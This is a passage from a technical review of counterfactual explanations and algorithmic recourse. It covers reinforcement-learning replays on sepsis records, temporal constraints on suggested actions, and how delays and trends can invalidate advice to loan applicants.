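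$$L_{T-1} = C, \qquad L_t = C + K L_{t+1}.$$

With $C = 1$ and $K = 1.1$, the values with three, two and one steps left are 3.31, 2.1 and 1. Suppose one state with three steps left is already known to earn at most −20. A state 0.5 away can then earn at most $-20 + 3.31 \times 0.5 \approx -18.3$, and the search can ignore it if another route offers more. The method calculates these limits for the observed states and for states from randomly changed action sequences. In the worst case, it is still as slow as trying everything.

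*Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the idea to continuous actions, such as exact doses. The method minimises a distance between action sequences instead of counting changes, because a tiny adjustment at every step would count as $T$ changes. It does not use a causal model, so unless the environment is deterministic or the random draws can be held fixed, it shows what other actions can achieve from the same starting point, but not what they would have achieved in the original episode. Saulières (2026) reviews more than 250 papers in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* and notes that counterfactual explanations are under-represented.

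### Sepsis in intensive care

Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez tested their search on hospital records of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The data covered 15,992 patients, each with 10 to 20 four-hour time steps. Nine of the state's 13 features changed over time, including the SOFA score, a standard rating of organ failure. The 25 actions combined five levels of intravenous fluids with five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The aim was to lower the sum of the SOFA scores over the episode.

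With 12 time steps and up to three changes, more than 3 million sequences are possible, but the search took about as much work as going through 7,355 of them. The median improvement was 5%, which Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez take as a sign that most treatment was close to optimal. The estimated improvement was at least 15% for 176 patients, about 1% of the total. For one patient with an improvement of 19.9%, the method suggested more fluids early on and vasopressors in place of some of the later fluids. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez call this case anecdotal but plausible, because other research has linked early fluids in septic shock to lower mortality.

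The largest estimated gains are also the most likely to be too high, because picking the best of 3 million sequences favours those for which the fitted model is too optimistic. The researchers recommend that experts examine these cases closely, which seems the right use for them. An improvement in the SOFA score does not necessarily mean survival, which the experiment did not model.

### Different models, different replays

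The most serious objection is that causal models can fit the same data and still disagree about an individual case, as the two models from Plečko and colleagues illustrated. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four possible outcomes. The outcomes lie end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each as long as its probability, and a random point on the line determines which one occurs. The order of the outcomes affects the replay even though it doesn't affect their probabilities.

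| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the observed action | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability under another action | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Replay after outcome 2, order 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Replay after outcome 2, order 1, 2, 4, 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Replay after outcome 2, Gumbel-Max | 0 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.23 |

If outcome 2 occurred, the point was between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the other action, points in that interval lead to outcome 3 in the first order and outcome 4 in the second. In the Gumbel-Max model, the outcome would usually still be 2. All three models have the same transition probabilities, so no data can distinguish them.

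A method can be exactly right on average and still wrong about each patient. Oberst and Sontag prove that replaying one fixed policy in all episodes and averaging the results gives the policy's ordinary expected reward under every model that fits the transitions. Checking the averages therefore does not reveal errors about individual patients.

#### Is stability a good assumption?

Counterfactual stability rules out the first order in the table. The other action makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before, so a switch from 2 to 3 would be strange. But stability is an assumption about the world, and *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models* (Haugh and Singal, 2022) shows that it can allow equally strange results. In the paper's example, the chances of a bad, better or best outcome are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 without treatment and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 with it. Even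 if doctors know that the treatment never makes anyone worse off, stability allows a bad outcome under treatment for an untreated patient whose outcome was "better", and the Gumbel-Max model gives it a probability of 6%.

Haugh and Singal also show that Gumbel-Max is not the only model that satisfies stability, a question Oberst and Sontag had left open. They recommend calculating the lowest and highest answers over all models that fit the data. They apply this to the case of a woman who died of breast cancer after her insurer wrongly refused to pay for scans. A court wants to know how likely she would have been to survive with the scans. A single number would be more convenient for the court than a range, but it would depend on an assumption that no evidence in the case could confirm.

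*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) derives formulas for such ranges when the states are observed. In the two-session example, without the stability assumption, the chance that theme B would have worked in the first session is between 0.375 and 0.625. The expected score from changing that session is therefore between 0.66 and 1.25, with the Gumbel-Max answer at the bottom of the range. Changing the first session is still the better choice in the worst case, so the recommendation is more certain than the size of its benefit.

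Ranges can become too wide to be useful over many steps. Lally and colleagues therefore keep the stability assumption and add a second one. It requires that an observed outcome not become less likely in the replay, and that an outcome that could have occurred but did not not become more likely. The second assumption is reasonable, but as untestable as the first. Even with both, the average range for a transition probability was 0.55 wide in a highly random navigation task, compared with 0.08 in a more predictable version.

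They then choose the policy with the best worst-case reward over these ranges. In a simulated sepsis task, its average worst-case reward was 1,660, compared with −85 for the Gumbel-Max policy. The new policy cannot do worse on this measure because it is chosen to maximise it, but the size of the gap shows how much can depend on the choice of causal model. However, the new policy is cautious and often repeats the observed actions when no alternative is guaranteed to be better. For one simulated sepsis patient with a very bad outcome, the Gumbel-Max policy did better on average.

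#### Uncertain probabilities

All of this assumes that the transition probabilities are known, but the therapy study had to estimate them from 73 patients. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) replaces each probability with a confidence interval. Its method looks for the fewest action changes that keep the expected reward above a chosen threshold for every transition probability in the intervals and every causal model that fits. In one navigation episode that ended in a fire, changing one action avoided the fire in most replays. With two changes, more than 60% of the replays also reached the goal.

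The Gumbel-Max version often underestimated how many changes were necessary. Someone relying on it might blame a single decision when changing that decision would not reliably have been enough. The new method needed only slightly more changes than a version given the true probabilities, but it learned from 100,000 simulated episodes. With data from 73 patients, the intervals would be much wider, and any number of changes might not be enough to guarantee an improvement.

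#### When the noise can be recovered exactly

Continuous states seem to avoid this problem. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez prove an identifiability theorem for models in which each component of the state has its own noise term and exactly one noise value leads to each result. If two such models have the same transition distributions, they produce the same replays. The proof uses percentiles. If blood pressure always rises with its noise term, a patient who ended up at the 30th percentile for one state and dose would also have ended up at the 30th percentile for any other. The transition distributions determine the blood pressure at each percentile.

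The proof assumes that noise pushes in the same direction under every action. In both models from Plečko and colleagues, each result corresponds to exactly one noise value, but the models disagree because the action reverses the sign of the noise in only one of them. The theorem therefore also requires that a patient keep the same percentile when the treatment changes. This may be plausible for small changes in dose, but it is less so for a drug that helps some patients and harms others.

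### Hidden reasons for past actions

All these replays can mislead if the people who took the actions knew something that is missing from the record, as with the shop that cut its prices when demand was high. If therapists choose cognitive restructuring mainly for patients who already seem ready to improve, it will look more effective than it is. Ranges over causal models do not solve this, because the transition probabilities themselves no longer describe what an action would do. Both Tsirtsis papers assume there are no such hidden causes, and Lally and colleagues leave the problem to future work.

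Oberst and Sontag demonstrate the danger with 1,000 simulated sepsis patients. The simulated doctors could see blood glucose and whether a patient had diabetes, but the researchers hid both from the model. A treatment policy learned from the remaining data was worse than the doctors' but looked better in two standard evaluations and in the replays. According to the replays, in 10% of the episodes a patient who died would probably have lived under the learned policy.

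The replays also helped reveal the error. In one of these cases, the policy would have stopped treatment, and all five replays ended with the patient leaving hospital. The full record showed that the patient's glucose had been dangerously low at several of the times when the policy would have withheld treatment. The model had learned that patients usually go home when the other vital signs are normal and treatment stops. A doctor could notice the error in the full record, which a patient who receives only the recommendation would not see.

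### Why hindsight is not yet advice

Even when a replay is correct, the action it favors can be a bad choice for the next decision, because the replay uses noise that nobody knew at the time. Suppose a standard dose changes a patient's severity score by a noise term $u$, which averages 0, and a high dose changes it by $1 + 3u$. One patient received the standard dose and the score fell by 1, so $u = -1$. The high dose would have lowered the score by 2, so it would have been better for this patient. For the next patient, whose noise is still unknown, the high dose raises the score by 1 on average.

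A search for the best past actions thus tends to favour risky actions at lucky moments. Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of actions may look suboptimal in retrospect even if the decision maker followed an optimal policy. In their simulations, the decision maker followed the optimal policy 95% of the time, but the relative gains from changing actions still grew as the process became more random. They suggest that explanations may be more valuable to decision makers when the process is more random, but part of the gain probably comes from knowing how chance events turned out.

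A hospital could turn such a finding into advice by taking a change that often appears in the replays, such as giving fluids earlier, and writing it as a fixed rule that uses only information available at the time. It could then evaluate the rule on all patients, including those it would have harmed. This evaluation averages out the luck of individual episodes but doesn't remove the effect of hidden causes, so the hospital may still need a trial.

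## Which actions are possible, in what order, and how long they take

A change that would have helped in the past is useful advice only if the person can still make it. Feasible advice must meet four conditions.

| Condition | Advice that fails it |
|---|---|
| The person can influence the variable | Lower one wave in your ECG |
| The moment has not passed | In month 4: repay £500 in month 1 |
| The order is allowed | Submit your documents before you open an application |
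| The effect arrives in time | Take a degree to get a loan you need in two months |

Suppose a plan $a$ consists of actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ at times $t_1 \le \dots \le t_n$. The set of actions open to a person then becomes

$$A(x) = \{\,a : \text{every } a_i \in V,\;\; t_1 \ge t_0,\;\; a \models \varphi,\;\; T(a) \le H\,\}.$$

$V$ contains everything the person can act on, and $t_0$ is the present. $a \models \varphi$ means that the plan $a$ follows the ordering rules $\varphi$. $T(a)$ is the time when the plan has had enough effect to change the decision, and $H$ is the deadline.

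### What a list of changeable features leaves out

For tabular data, researchers usually describe feasibility by listing the features that may change. *RecourseBench* (2026), a framework for comparing recourse methods, fixes sex and age in census data on income and lets the socioeconomic features change. In its credit data, it fixes sex and age group and lets financial behaviour change. For a time series, the equivalent is a list of channels that may change.

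Such a list can show that a patient can change their physical activity but not their ECG, an example from Chukwu and colleagues. But exercise may alter the ECG over time, and a method that holds the ECG fixed would leave out this effect. Beretta and Cinquini (2023), in *The Importance of Time in Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, therefore separate what a person can act on from what can change as a result. In their loan model, the applicant cannot set the duration directly, but it changes when the applicant asks for a different amount.

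The list does not distinguish past from future, so if it includes debt, even the debt recorded for past months counts as changeable. One could fix this by marking each month of each channel separately, with past months unchangeable.

Marking single values does not help with order, though. In a rental application, an automatic check and a manual check might each be acceptable in second or third position, but the agency may allow them in only one order. Whether an event can come third then depends on which event came second.

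Nobody can choose their age, but a constraint that holds it fixed, taken literally, rules out every plan that takes time. Someone who finishes a four-year degree is four years older, so a method that changes education but keeps age fixed describes a person who earned the degree without getting any older.

### Rules about the order of events

*Guiding the generation of counterfactual explanations through temporal background knowledge* (Buliga, Di Francescomarino and colleagues, 2024) describes a bank customer who wants to know why his loan application failed. One suggestion is to answer the bank's request for missing information at once instead of waiting for a reminder. Another is to submit the documents before creating the application, which is impossible. A method that treats each position in the trace as an ordinary feature cannot rule out the second suggestion.

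*Generating Counterfactual Explanations Under Temporal Constraints* (Buliga, Di Francescomarino and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that guarantees its counterfactuals satisfy temporal constraints. In its example, a rental application goes through these events: application, automatic check, manual check, phone call, confirmation that the application is valid, offer, phone call, appointment. A model predicts that the negotiation will fail. The estate agency must carry out an automatic check, and any manual check must come after it. The agency must also use the same mode of communication throughout.

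Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences, expresses the first rule as

$$(\neg\,\text{manual})\;\mathsf{U}\;\text{automatic}.$$

The symbol $\neg$ means "not" and $\mathsf{U}$ means "until", so no manual check may occur until an automatic check does, and an automatic check must occur at some point. The communication rule uses $\mathsf{F}$, which means "at some point", and $\wedge$, which means "and". It includes

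$$\neg(\mathsf{F}\,\text{phone} \wedge \mathsf{F}\,\text{e-mail}),$$

and the same statement for the other two pairs of phone, e-mail and text message.

Replacing the appointment with an event in which the customer sends the required documents breaks neither rule. Swapping the two checks breaks the first rule, and informing the customer of the offer by e-mail after a phone call breaks the second.

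#### From a rule to an automaton

A program can check a rule by turning it into an automaton, which reads the trace one event at a time and is always in one of a few states. The automaton for the check rule has three states.

| Current state | After an automatic check | After a manual check | After any other event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Satisfied | Violated | Waiting |
| Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
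| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

The automaton starts in "waiting", and a trace complies if it leaves the automaton in "satisfied". The second event of the original application moves the automaton to "satisfied". If the manual check came second, the automaton would enter "violated" and could never leave.

The search for counterfactuals uses a genetic algorithm with two restricted operations. One is crossover, which combines two candidates. It first copies from the original trace every event that a rule mentions. It then fills each remaining position with an event from one of the candidates, unless a rule mentions that event, in which case it keeps the original one.

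Mutation replaces single events and has two versions, aPriori and Online. aPriori never changes an event that a rule mentions, and it replaces other events only with events that no rule mentions. Online runs the automaton up to the event being replaced and accepts any replacement that leads to the same next state as the original event. Both versions choose replacements only from events that occur at the same position in past traces.

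If the check rule is the only rule, the automaton is already in "satisfied" before the first phone call, in fourth position, and nothing can break the rule any more. Online may then replace the call with any event, including another check, while aPriori excludes the checks. If the communication rule is added, aPriori cannot replace this call because the rule mentions phone calls, and Online cannot because the call takes the automaton from "no mode used" to "phone used". The second call does not change the state, so Online can replace it with anything except an e-mail or a text message.

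Every replacement that Online accepts keeps the automaton on the same path of states, so a trace that complied before the replacement still complies after it. Buliga and colleagues prove this for both versions and for crossover.

The guarantee also excludes some traces that are allowed. An agency that used e-mail from start to finish would comply, but mutation cannot turn the calls into e-mails, because even the first replacement would lead to a different state. The operations keep the trace the same length, so they cannot insert or remove events.

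#### Results on loan and insurance traces

The tests used 4,800 simulated insurance claims and two collections of real loan applications, of 4,685 and 31,413 traces. The loan traces averaged 35 events. One baseline was an ordinary genetic algorithm that rewarded compliance but did not enforce it. A second baseline repeated each mutation until the result complied.

The table gives results for the larger loan dataset when the rules mentioned half of all event types. Distance is the average share of positions where the counterfactual differs from the original, and diversity is the same measure between counterfactuals for one trace.

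| Method | Distance | Diversity | Run time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary genetic algorithm | 0.60 | 0.61 | 288 |
| Mutate and retry | 0.17 | 0.18 | 566 |
| aPriori | 0.09 | 0.11 | 261 |
| Online | 0.18 | 0.19 | 463 |

The restricted methods stay much closer to the original, partly because by design they cannot change many of the events. This restriction also makes their suggestions resemble one another. When the rules mentioned only a tenth of the event types, the distances were 0.59 for the ordinary algorithm and 0.44 for aPriori, and on the shorter insurance traces the ordinary algorithm was about as close as the others.

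The ordinary algorithm complied with the rules in 80% to 99% of cases on average, depending on how many event types the rules mentioned. That may be good enough for an analyst who can discard the results that break the rules. But at 80%, an applicant who receives five suggestions should expect one of them to be impossible, and may not know which.

A trace can comply with the rules and still not be feasible for the applicant. In the rental example, one compliant suggestion replaces the manual check with a phone call, but the agency decides on both. All the suggestions also change events that have already happened. To produce advice, one could keep the recorded events, start the automaton in the state they led to, and search for continuations that change only the applicant's actions. In the example, the automaton would start with the check rule satisfied and "phone used", and the applicant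 could still send the documents.

#### Where the rules come from

Buliga and colleagues assume someone has written the rules down. Stevens, De Smedt and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Feasible and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Outcome Prediction of Business Processes*, instead learn them from past cases. They keep patterns that hold in every recorded case and patterns that hold in every case with the desired outcome.

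Learning the rules for the order of actions from past records saves work, but an order that every record follows may be a habit rather than a requirement. If every successful tenant in the records viewed the flat before sending documents, the method would forbid sending them first, although the agency might accept this. A single recording error could also remove a real rule by creating a false exception to it. An expert can probably correct a short list of learned rules faster than they could write one from scratch.

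### When one action makes the next one easier

Several sequences may be possible but take different amounts of effort. Naumann and Ntoutsi (2021), in *Consequence-aware Sequential Counterfactual Generation*, define the cost of an action as

$$c_i = b_i \cdot g_i,$$

where $b_i$ is the effort it would take on its own and $g_i$ is a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the actions before it. A value of 0.5 means that earlier actions, or the person's starting position, have halved the effort.

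In one example, someone wants a higher salary and plans to get a degree, move to the United States and become a developer. The degree takes half the effort outside the United States, where tuition is cheaper. Two factors affect the effort of getting the job: being in the United States and having a degree. Each is 0.5 if the person has that advantage and 1 if not. The method averages them, so the job takes 0.75 of the full effort with one advantage and 0.5 with both.

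Naumann and Ntoutsi calculate a total effort of 27.5 for moving, then changing jobs, then studying, and 22.5 for studying, then moving, then changing jobs. Efforts of 5 for the degree, 15 for the move and 10 for the job reproduce these totals.

| Order | Degree | Move | Job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree, move, job | 2.5 | 15 | 5 | 22.5 |
| Move, job, degree | 5 | 15 | 7.5 | 27.5 |
| Job, move, degree | 5 | 15 | 10 | 30 |

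All three orders lead to the same final profile, so a method that compares only the original and final profiles cannot choose between them.

The method searches for the actions, their values and their order together. Naumann and Ntoutsi tested it on 100 people from census data and 100 from German credit data. They compared it with an earlier method, which they had to limit to two actions because it was slow. For plans of that length, the new method usually found ones that took less effort on the census data and did about equally well on the credit data. It also offered a median of seven plans per person on the census data and four on the credit data.

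For the census data, the researchers specified that education makes it easier to increase capital gains. In the resulting plans, education never came after an increase in capital gains. This shows that the search uses the relationships it is given. However, the researchers chose those relationships themselves, and nobody carried out a plan.

The order that takes the least effort can also be slow. In the example, the degree takes four years, and the person has to finish it before moving. The effort $b_i$ can include years of study, but a person who has to earn more by next spring needs a limit on the total time.

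### Delay as part of the cost

Beretta and Cinquini point out that causal methods without a time dimension can favour root causes, the variables at the start of long causal chains. For example, education improves skills, which lead to a better job and a higher income, so a small change in education may have a large total effect, even if that effect takes years to appear.

Their remedy is to label each arrow in the causal graph with a response time and add the delay to the cost:

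$$\mathrm{cost}(a) = \lVert\delta\rVert + \lambda\,\tau(a).$$

Here $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is the size of the changes the person makes, $\tau(a)$ is the delay, and $\lambda$ is the amount of effort equivalent to one unit of delay. In the simplest version, $\tau(a)$ is the longest total response time along any path from a changed variable to the outcome, so if a plan changes several variables, the slowest one determines the delay. This assumes the person can start all the actions at the same time. If a six-month course has to come before a three-month job search, the delay is nine months instead of six.

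One slow path can determine this measure even if it contributes little to the effect. If 90% of an action's effect arrives after one year and 10% after ten, the longest path gives a delay of ten years. Beretta and Cinquini therefore also propose an average weighted by each path's share of the effect, which gives $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 10 = 1.9$ years. But this average can be too optimistic. If half of the effect is immediate and half takes ten years, the average is five years, when an applicant who needs the full effect would still be refused.

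#### Education or income

In one experiment with 10,000 simulated loan applicants, researchers changed one variable at a time, at equal cost, and measured the effect on the credit outcome. Per unit of cost, education moved the outcome by 0.181 and income by 0.137, so a method that ignores time would recommend education.

An effect of 1 would cost $1/0.181 = 5.5$ units through education and $1/0.137 = 7.3$ units through income. If education takes four years longer, which is an assumption for this example, the two options are equally good when

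$$5.5 + 4\lambda = 7.3, \quad \text{or} \quad \lambda \approx 0.44.$$

Income is the better recommendation as soon as a year counts for more than 0.44 units of effort.

This threshold depends on how much the applicant must improve. An effect of 1 covers the entire range of the outcome. Someone who needs a tenth of that would save only 0.18 units by choosing education but would still have to wait four more years, so raising income is the better choice if each year of waiting counts for more than 0.044 units. Advice that ignores time can therefore do the most harm to people who just missed approval.

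A method that ignores time can clearly recommend changes that take too long, but whether it favours root causes depends on the equations and on how one measures effort. Beretta and Cinquini's experiment supports such a bias, but they measured each change relative to the part of a variable's variation that its causes do not explain. Age, education and job explain most of the variation in income. By their equations, dividing by the total variation instead would make income about one and a half times as effective as education per unit of effort. In an earlier simulation of the same credit problem, which they also examined, the effects were 0.000 for education and 0.058 for income.

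#### A penalty or a deadline

Beretta and Cinquini also describe setting a maximum time for the plan instead. For example, someone who wants to buy a house within two months of applying for a loan can't use a plan that takes three years, even if it is easier.

With a penalty for delay, a large enough saving in effort can make up for any delay, and the method always recommends something. With a deadline, the method may report that no plan works, which is more useful than an impossible recommendation. Most people can also state a deadline more easily than they can say how much standardised effort a year is worth. But a two-year deadline treats one-month and 23-month plans alike, so it makes sense to add a penalty for delay among the plans that meet the deadline.

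A larger action can bring the result sooner, so an action's delay is not always fixed. Suppose the lender requires the borrower with the £10,000 card balance, 80% of which carries over each month, to have a latest balance of at most £9,000. If she cuts her spending by the same amount every month, the smallest sufficient cut is larger when the deadline is earlier.

| Deadline in months | Smallest monthly cut | Total cut by the deadline |
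|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| 2 | £556 | £1,111 |
| 4 | £339 | £1,355 |
| 8 | £240 | £1,922 |
| 12 | £215 | £2,577 |

A longer deadline lowers the required monthly cut towards £200, which is enough in the long run, but increases the total amount cut. This trade-off follows directly from a model of how the balance changes from month to month, but a single response time on the arrow from spending to balance could not represent it.

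### Who can afford to wait

Beretta extends the argument to fairness. Two applicants from different social groups might receive recommendations that take equal effort, but one can reapply after six months and the other after 18. Comparing effort alone would miss this difference. The second applicant may lose a home or a place at university because of the longer wait, and such delays can add to existing disadvantages.

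People also differ in how much time matters to them. An applicant close to retirement has fewer years to recover from a financial setback than a younger one, so the weight $\lambda$ may need to be higher. A lender could set $\lambda$ by age group, but age is a poor guide to individual circumstances. Beretta also suggests letting applicants set their own maximum time with each request, so the lender doesn't have to guess.

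Setting a time limit removes slow actions from the causal graph. Under a one-year limit, only the first applicant above has recourse, but under a two-year limit both do, with equal effort. Beretta therefore proposes calling a method fair only if its recommendations remain fair under any time limit.

Taken strictly, this definition requires nearly equal delays across groups. If recourse takes 12 months for one group and 13 for another, a limit of 12 months leaves only the first group with an option. A lender may be unable to equalize delays that come from the job market or the school year. The definition may work better as a test that shows at which limits a group loses its options. Beretta illustrates the argument with scenarios and does not measure how delays differ between real groups.

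### Whether counterfactuals are the right form of advice

All these methods need information about what a person can do and when, but a lender rarely knows that an applicant looks after a child in the evenings or that a course starts only in autumn. A counterfactual gives one specific target, and if the person cannot reach it in time, it may not help them find another.

Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, tested this with a problem about timing. Participants acted as career counsellors for students whose internship applications had failed. Each student had zero to five stars in four skills, and each course added one star. Participants could choose up to four courses over three semesters and had to get the student accepted as early as possible. They received a small bonus for each success, and a larger one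 for faster plans.

For each refusal, participants saw either a counterfactual, which described the closest set of skills that would have been enough, or a list of reason codes, which named the three most important skills in order. Neither explanation took the course timetable into account. In some tasks, the student could complete the counterfactual's courses in two semesters. In others, those courses took three, although a different selection would have worked in two.

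| Result for 100 participants | Counterfactual | Reason codes |
|---|---|---|
| Applications accepted | 78.5% | 77.2% |
| Semesters needed when the timetable suited the advice | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| Semesters needed when it did not | 2.90 | 2.47 |

The difference in acceptance was not significant. When the timetable was unsuitable, counterfactuals led to clearly slower plans. Every successful plan took two or three semesters, and about nine in ten took three when participants saw a counterfactual, compared with roughly half when they saw reason codes. Most participants followed the counterfactual, whereas those with reason codes mentioned time more often when describing their choices.

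In a further experiment, adding the size of each skill's influence to the list of reasons brought no significant improvement. In another, showing two counterfactuals instead of one raised the acceptance rate above that for reason codes, but the plans were still slower when the timetable was unsuitable.

These results may be evidence against advice that ignores time rather than against counterfactuals in general. A method that accounted for the timetable would have recommended the two-semester plan, and when the timetable suited the advice, counterfactuals did slightly better than reason codes. The task also favoured reason codes, because the model gave each skill the same weight for every student. With time-series data, a borrower given a reason such as "debt too high" still doesn't know whether to repay more now or keep repaying at the same rate for longer.

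This reply is only partly convincing, because no system will know everything that matters to a person. Upadhyay and colleagues left out the timetable to represent such unknown circumstances. Asking the person may be a better solution. According to the research reviewed in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026), people benefit more from stating which changes are impossible, or the range in which they can act, than from ranking features by priority. A student could then rule out summer courses without explaining why.

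Chukwu and colleagues argue that designers should develop recourse together with the people who will use it, starting from who they are, what they can act on and in what situation. They base this mainly on the gap between technical measures and practical use. Their own experiments tested the effect of noise and did not involve users.

*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of that gap. In a pilot study with 20 people, participants preferred the counterfactual that scored best on proximity in only 64% of cases. A model of how people weigh the changes predicted their choices with 84% accuracy.

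Asking people which explanation they prefer is also not a reliable way to find out which one leads to faster plans. In the first internship experiment, 74% of participants said they preferred counterfactuals to reason codes, even though counterfactuals had led to slower plans whenever the timetable was unsuitable.

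## Recourse that still works after the person has acted

A borrower can follow a feasible plan exactly and still be refused again. In *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, De Toni, Teso and colleagues argue that this happens because actions take time. The person's circumstances and surroundings change in the meantime, through inflation, the job market or events in the person's own life. The advice was right for the record at the beginning, but the lender judges the record at the end. Unless both records call for the same change, the recommended change will be too small or too large.

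Few people would dispute these premises. The size of the error in the advice is harder to estimate, and it depends on the person as well as the trend.

### A falling trend worked by hand

Their main example has a single variable, which could be an applicant's income relative to the lender's requirement. Leaving out some of the noise, its value at time $t$ is

$$X_t = \alpha X_{t-1} - ct + U_t,$$

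and the lender approves if it is at least 0. Let $\alpha = 0.5$ and $c = 0.1$, let the noise $U_t$ average zero, and let the current time be 10. An applicant whose previous value was 0 can expect a value of −1 now, so they need to add 1. If they act one step later, half of that shortfall remains and the trend takes off another 1.1, so they need to add 1.6.

| Previous value | Change needed now | One step later | Two steps later | Three steps later |
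|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| −8 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.8 |

The first applicant will be refused if they follow today's advice and finish even one step late. De Toni and colleagues conclude that the required change grows with the delay when the trend is falling. This is true of the first applicant but not of the second, who starts far below the level the trend alone would have brought them to (−1.6). Their value recovers towards that level faster than the trend falls. Today's advice would still work for them three steps from now, but they would do almost twice as much as necessary. With these numbers, the required change grows from the start only if the previous value is above −2.4.

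### What the theorems rule out

One theorem assumes that each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise, that the equations are known, and that there are no hidden common causes. Even under these assumptions, nobody can calculate exactly what will happen to one person after a future action unless the noise has no variance, because abduction can recover only past noise. Advice tailored to an individual is therefore never certain to work with the least effort.

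Advice can fall short of this standard and still be very useful. Suppose a borrower expects a card balance of £10,000 next month, with a standard deviation of £500, and needs it to be at most £9,000. The smallest sufficient cut in her spending might turn out to be £700 or £1,600, and no method can identify it in advance. But a cut of £1,820 will be enough 95% of the time.

Under a more encouraging theorem, the best advice for a group of similar people stays the best at any delay if the process is stationary, the classifier never changes, and the classifier gives different scores to any two different records. The last condition is strong, because a weighted sum of income and savings gives the same score to many combinations of the two. The proof also compares averages over the population, and stationarity does not keep advice right for someone who starts far from the average. In the example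 above, removing the trend makes the process stationary, but the applicant who starts at −8 still needs to add 4 now, 2 one step later and 1 after that.

Some existing methods add a safety margin by looking for an action that would work for every record within a fixed distance of the person's own. De Toni and colleagues prove that for any fixed margin there is a trend that makes the action fail. Their proof constructs a trend that has no effect until the person acts and then exactly cancels the action. A margin may still work well against ordinary trends. If the applicant who started at 0 adds 3 instead of 1, the action works for any delay of up to six steps and fails from the seventh. A large enough margin would always cover a seasonal trend, since such a trend stays within limits, but the person would have to prepare for the worst season even if they applied in the best one.

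### Planning for a forecast

The time-aware algorithm in the same paper replaces the fixed margin with a forecast. For a chosen delay, it takes these steps:

1. Use a model of how the person's variables develop to draw a sample of possible future states.
2. Find the state in which the current version of the action does worst.
3. Adjust the action so that it does better there, with a penalty for effort.
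4. Repeat until the action is expected to work in every sampled future, or until the search stops making progress.

If three sampled futures for the applicant are −1.5, −2.0 and −2.7, the advice is to add 2.7, enough to offset the worst of them. The experiments used 20 samples. With one variable and a correct forecast, the real future has a one in 21 chance of being worse than all 20, so the advice would work about 95% of the time. Drawing more samples makes the advice more likely to work but harder to follow. The search has to run separately for each delay and each combination of variables the person might change.

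In simulations with three variables and known equations, this method kept a higher validity over time than methods with fixed margins, whether the trend was linear, seasonal or both. A harder test used census data (Adult), data on reoffending (COMPAS) and a partly synthetic population of loan applicants (Loan). The researchers simulated how these people's records developed over 100 steps and added their own trend to each dataset: falling working hours in Adult, falling income in Loan and a rising number of previous offences in COMPAS. All methods used equations learned from the first 50 steps. The table gives the validity of the time-aware method first, then that of the best of six alternatives.

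| Data | Step 50 | Step 60 | Step 70 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.97 | 0.95 / 0.97 | 0.96 / 0.97 |
| COMPAS | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.94 | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.78 / 0.87 |
| Loan | 0.82 / 0.92 | 0.89 / 0.65 | 0.84 / 0.66 | 0.72 / 0.39 |

This comparison gives the alternatives an advantage, because the best one varied from cell to cell and a lender could not have known which to choose. The time-aware method was clearly better on Loan from step 60 onwards, but at step 100 its validity had a standard deviation of 0.41 across ten runs. That is close to the largest possible for an average of 0.72, so the method probably worked for almost everyone in most runs and for almost nobody in the others.

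On COMPAS, the learned model underestimated the trend, and the advice was too weak by step 100. When the researchers replaced the learned model with the true process, validity was perfect at every step on both COMPAS and Loan. The error therefore came from the forecast rather than the search. COMPAS is also an odd test of advice, since the only variable the methods could change was the number of previous offences, which nobody can reduce.

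Accounting for time also changed the recommendations. On Loan, the time-aware advice included raising income, which was falling, while the other methods left it out. On Adult, the time-aware method recommended only longer working hours, while a causal method with a margin also recommended more education. Following the time-aware advice usually took more effort, but on Adult it took less.

No public dataset follows the same applicants from a refusal through their actions to a second decision. Banks have such records but rarely share them. The strength of the trends that real applicants face is therefore unknown.

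### A second attempt with new luck

A forecast of someone's future also depends on how much of their past noise carries over. In the resit example from Plečko and colleagues, ability carries over to the second attempt but luck on the day does not, so predicting the second result by reusing all the noise from the first can be badly wrong.

Suppose scores average 60, which is also the pass mark. Ability and luck on the day are both normally distributed, with ability contributing a variance of 75 and luck 25. A student scores 55, and going to office hours adds 6 points. If the student's luck stayed the same, they would score 61 and be certain to pass.

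If the student's luck is new on the resit, only the part of the 5-point shortfall due to ability carries over. Ability accounts for three quarters of the variance, so the best estimate of that part is 3.75 points, and the expected resit score is $60 - 3.75 + 6 = 62.25$. The variance is 18.75 from the remaining uncertainty about the student's ability plus 25 from the new luck, so the standard deviation is 6.6 and the chance of reaching 60 is about 63%.

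| Student | Chance of passing with the old luck | Chance of passing with new luck |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 55, no office hours | 0% | 29% |
| Scored 55, office hours | 100% | 63% |
| Scored 50, office hours | 0% | 41% |

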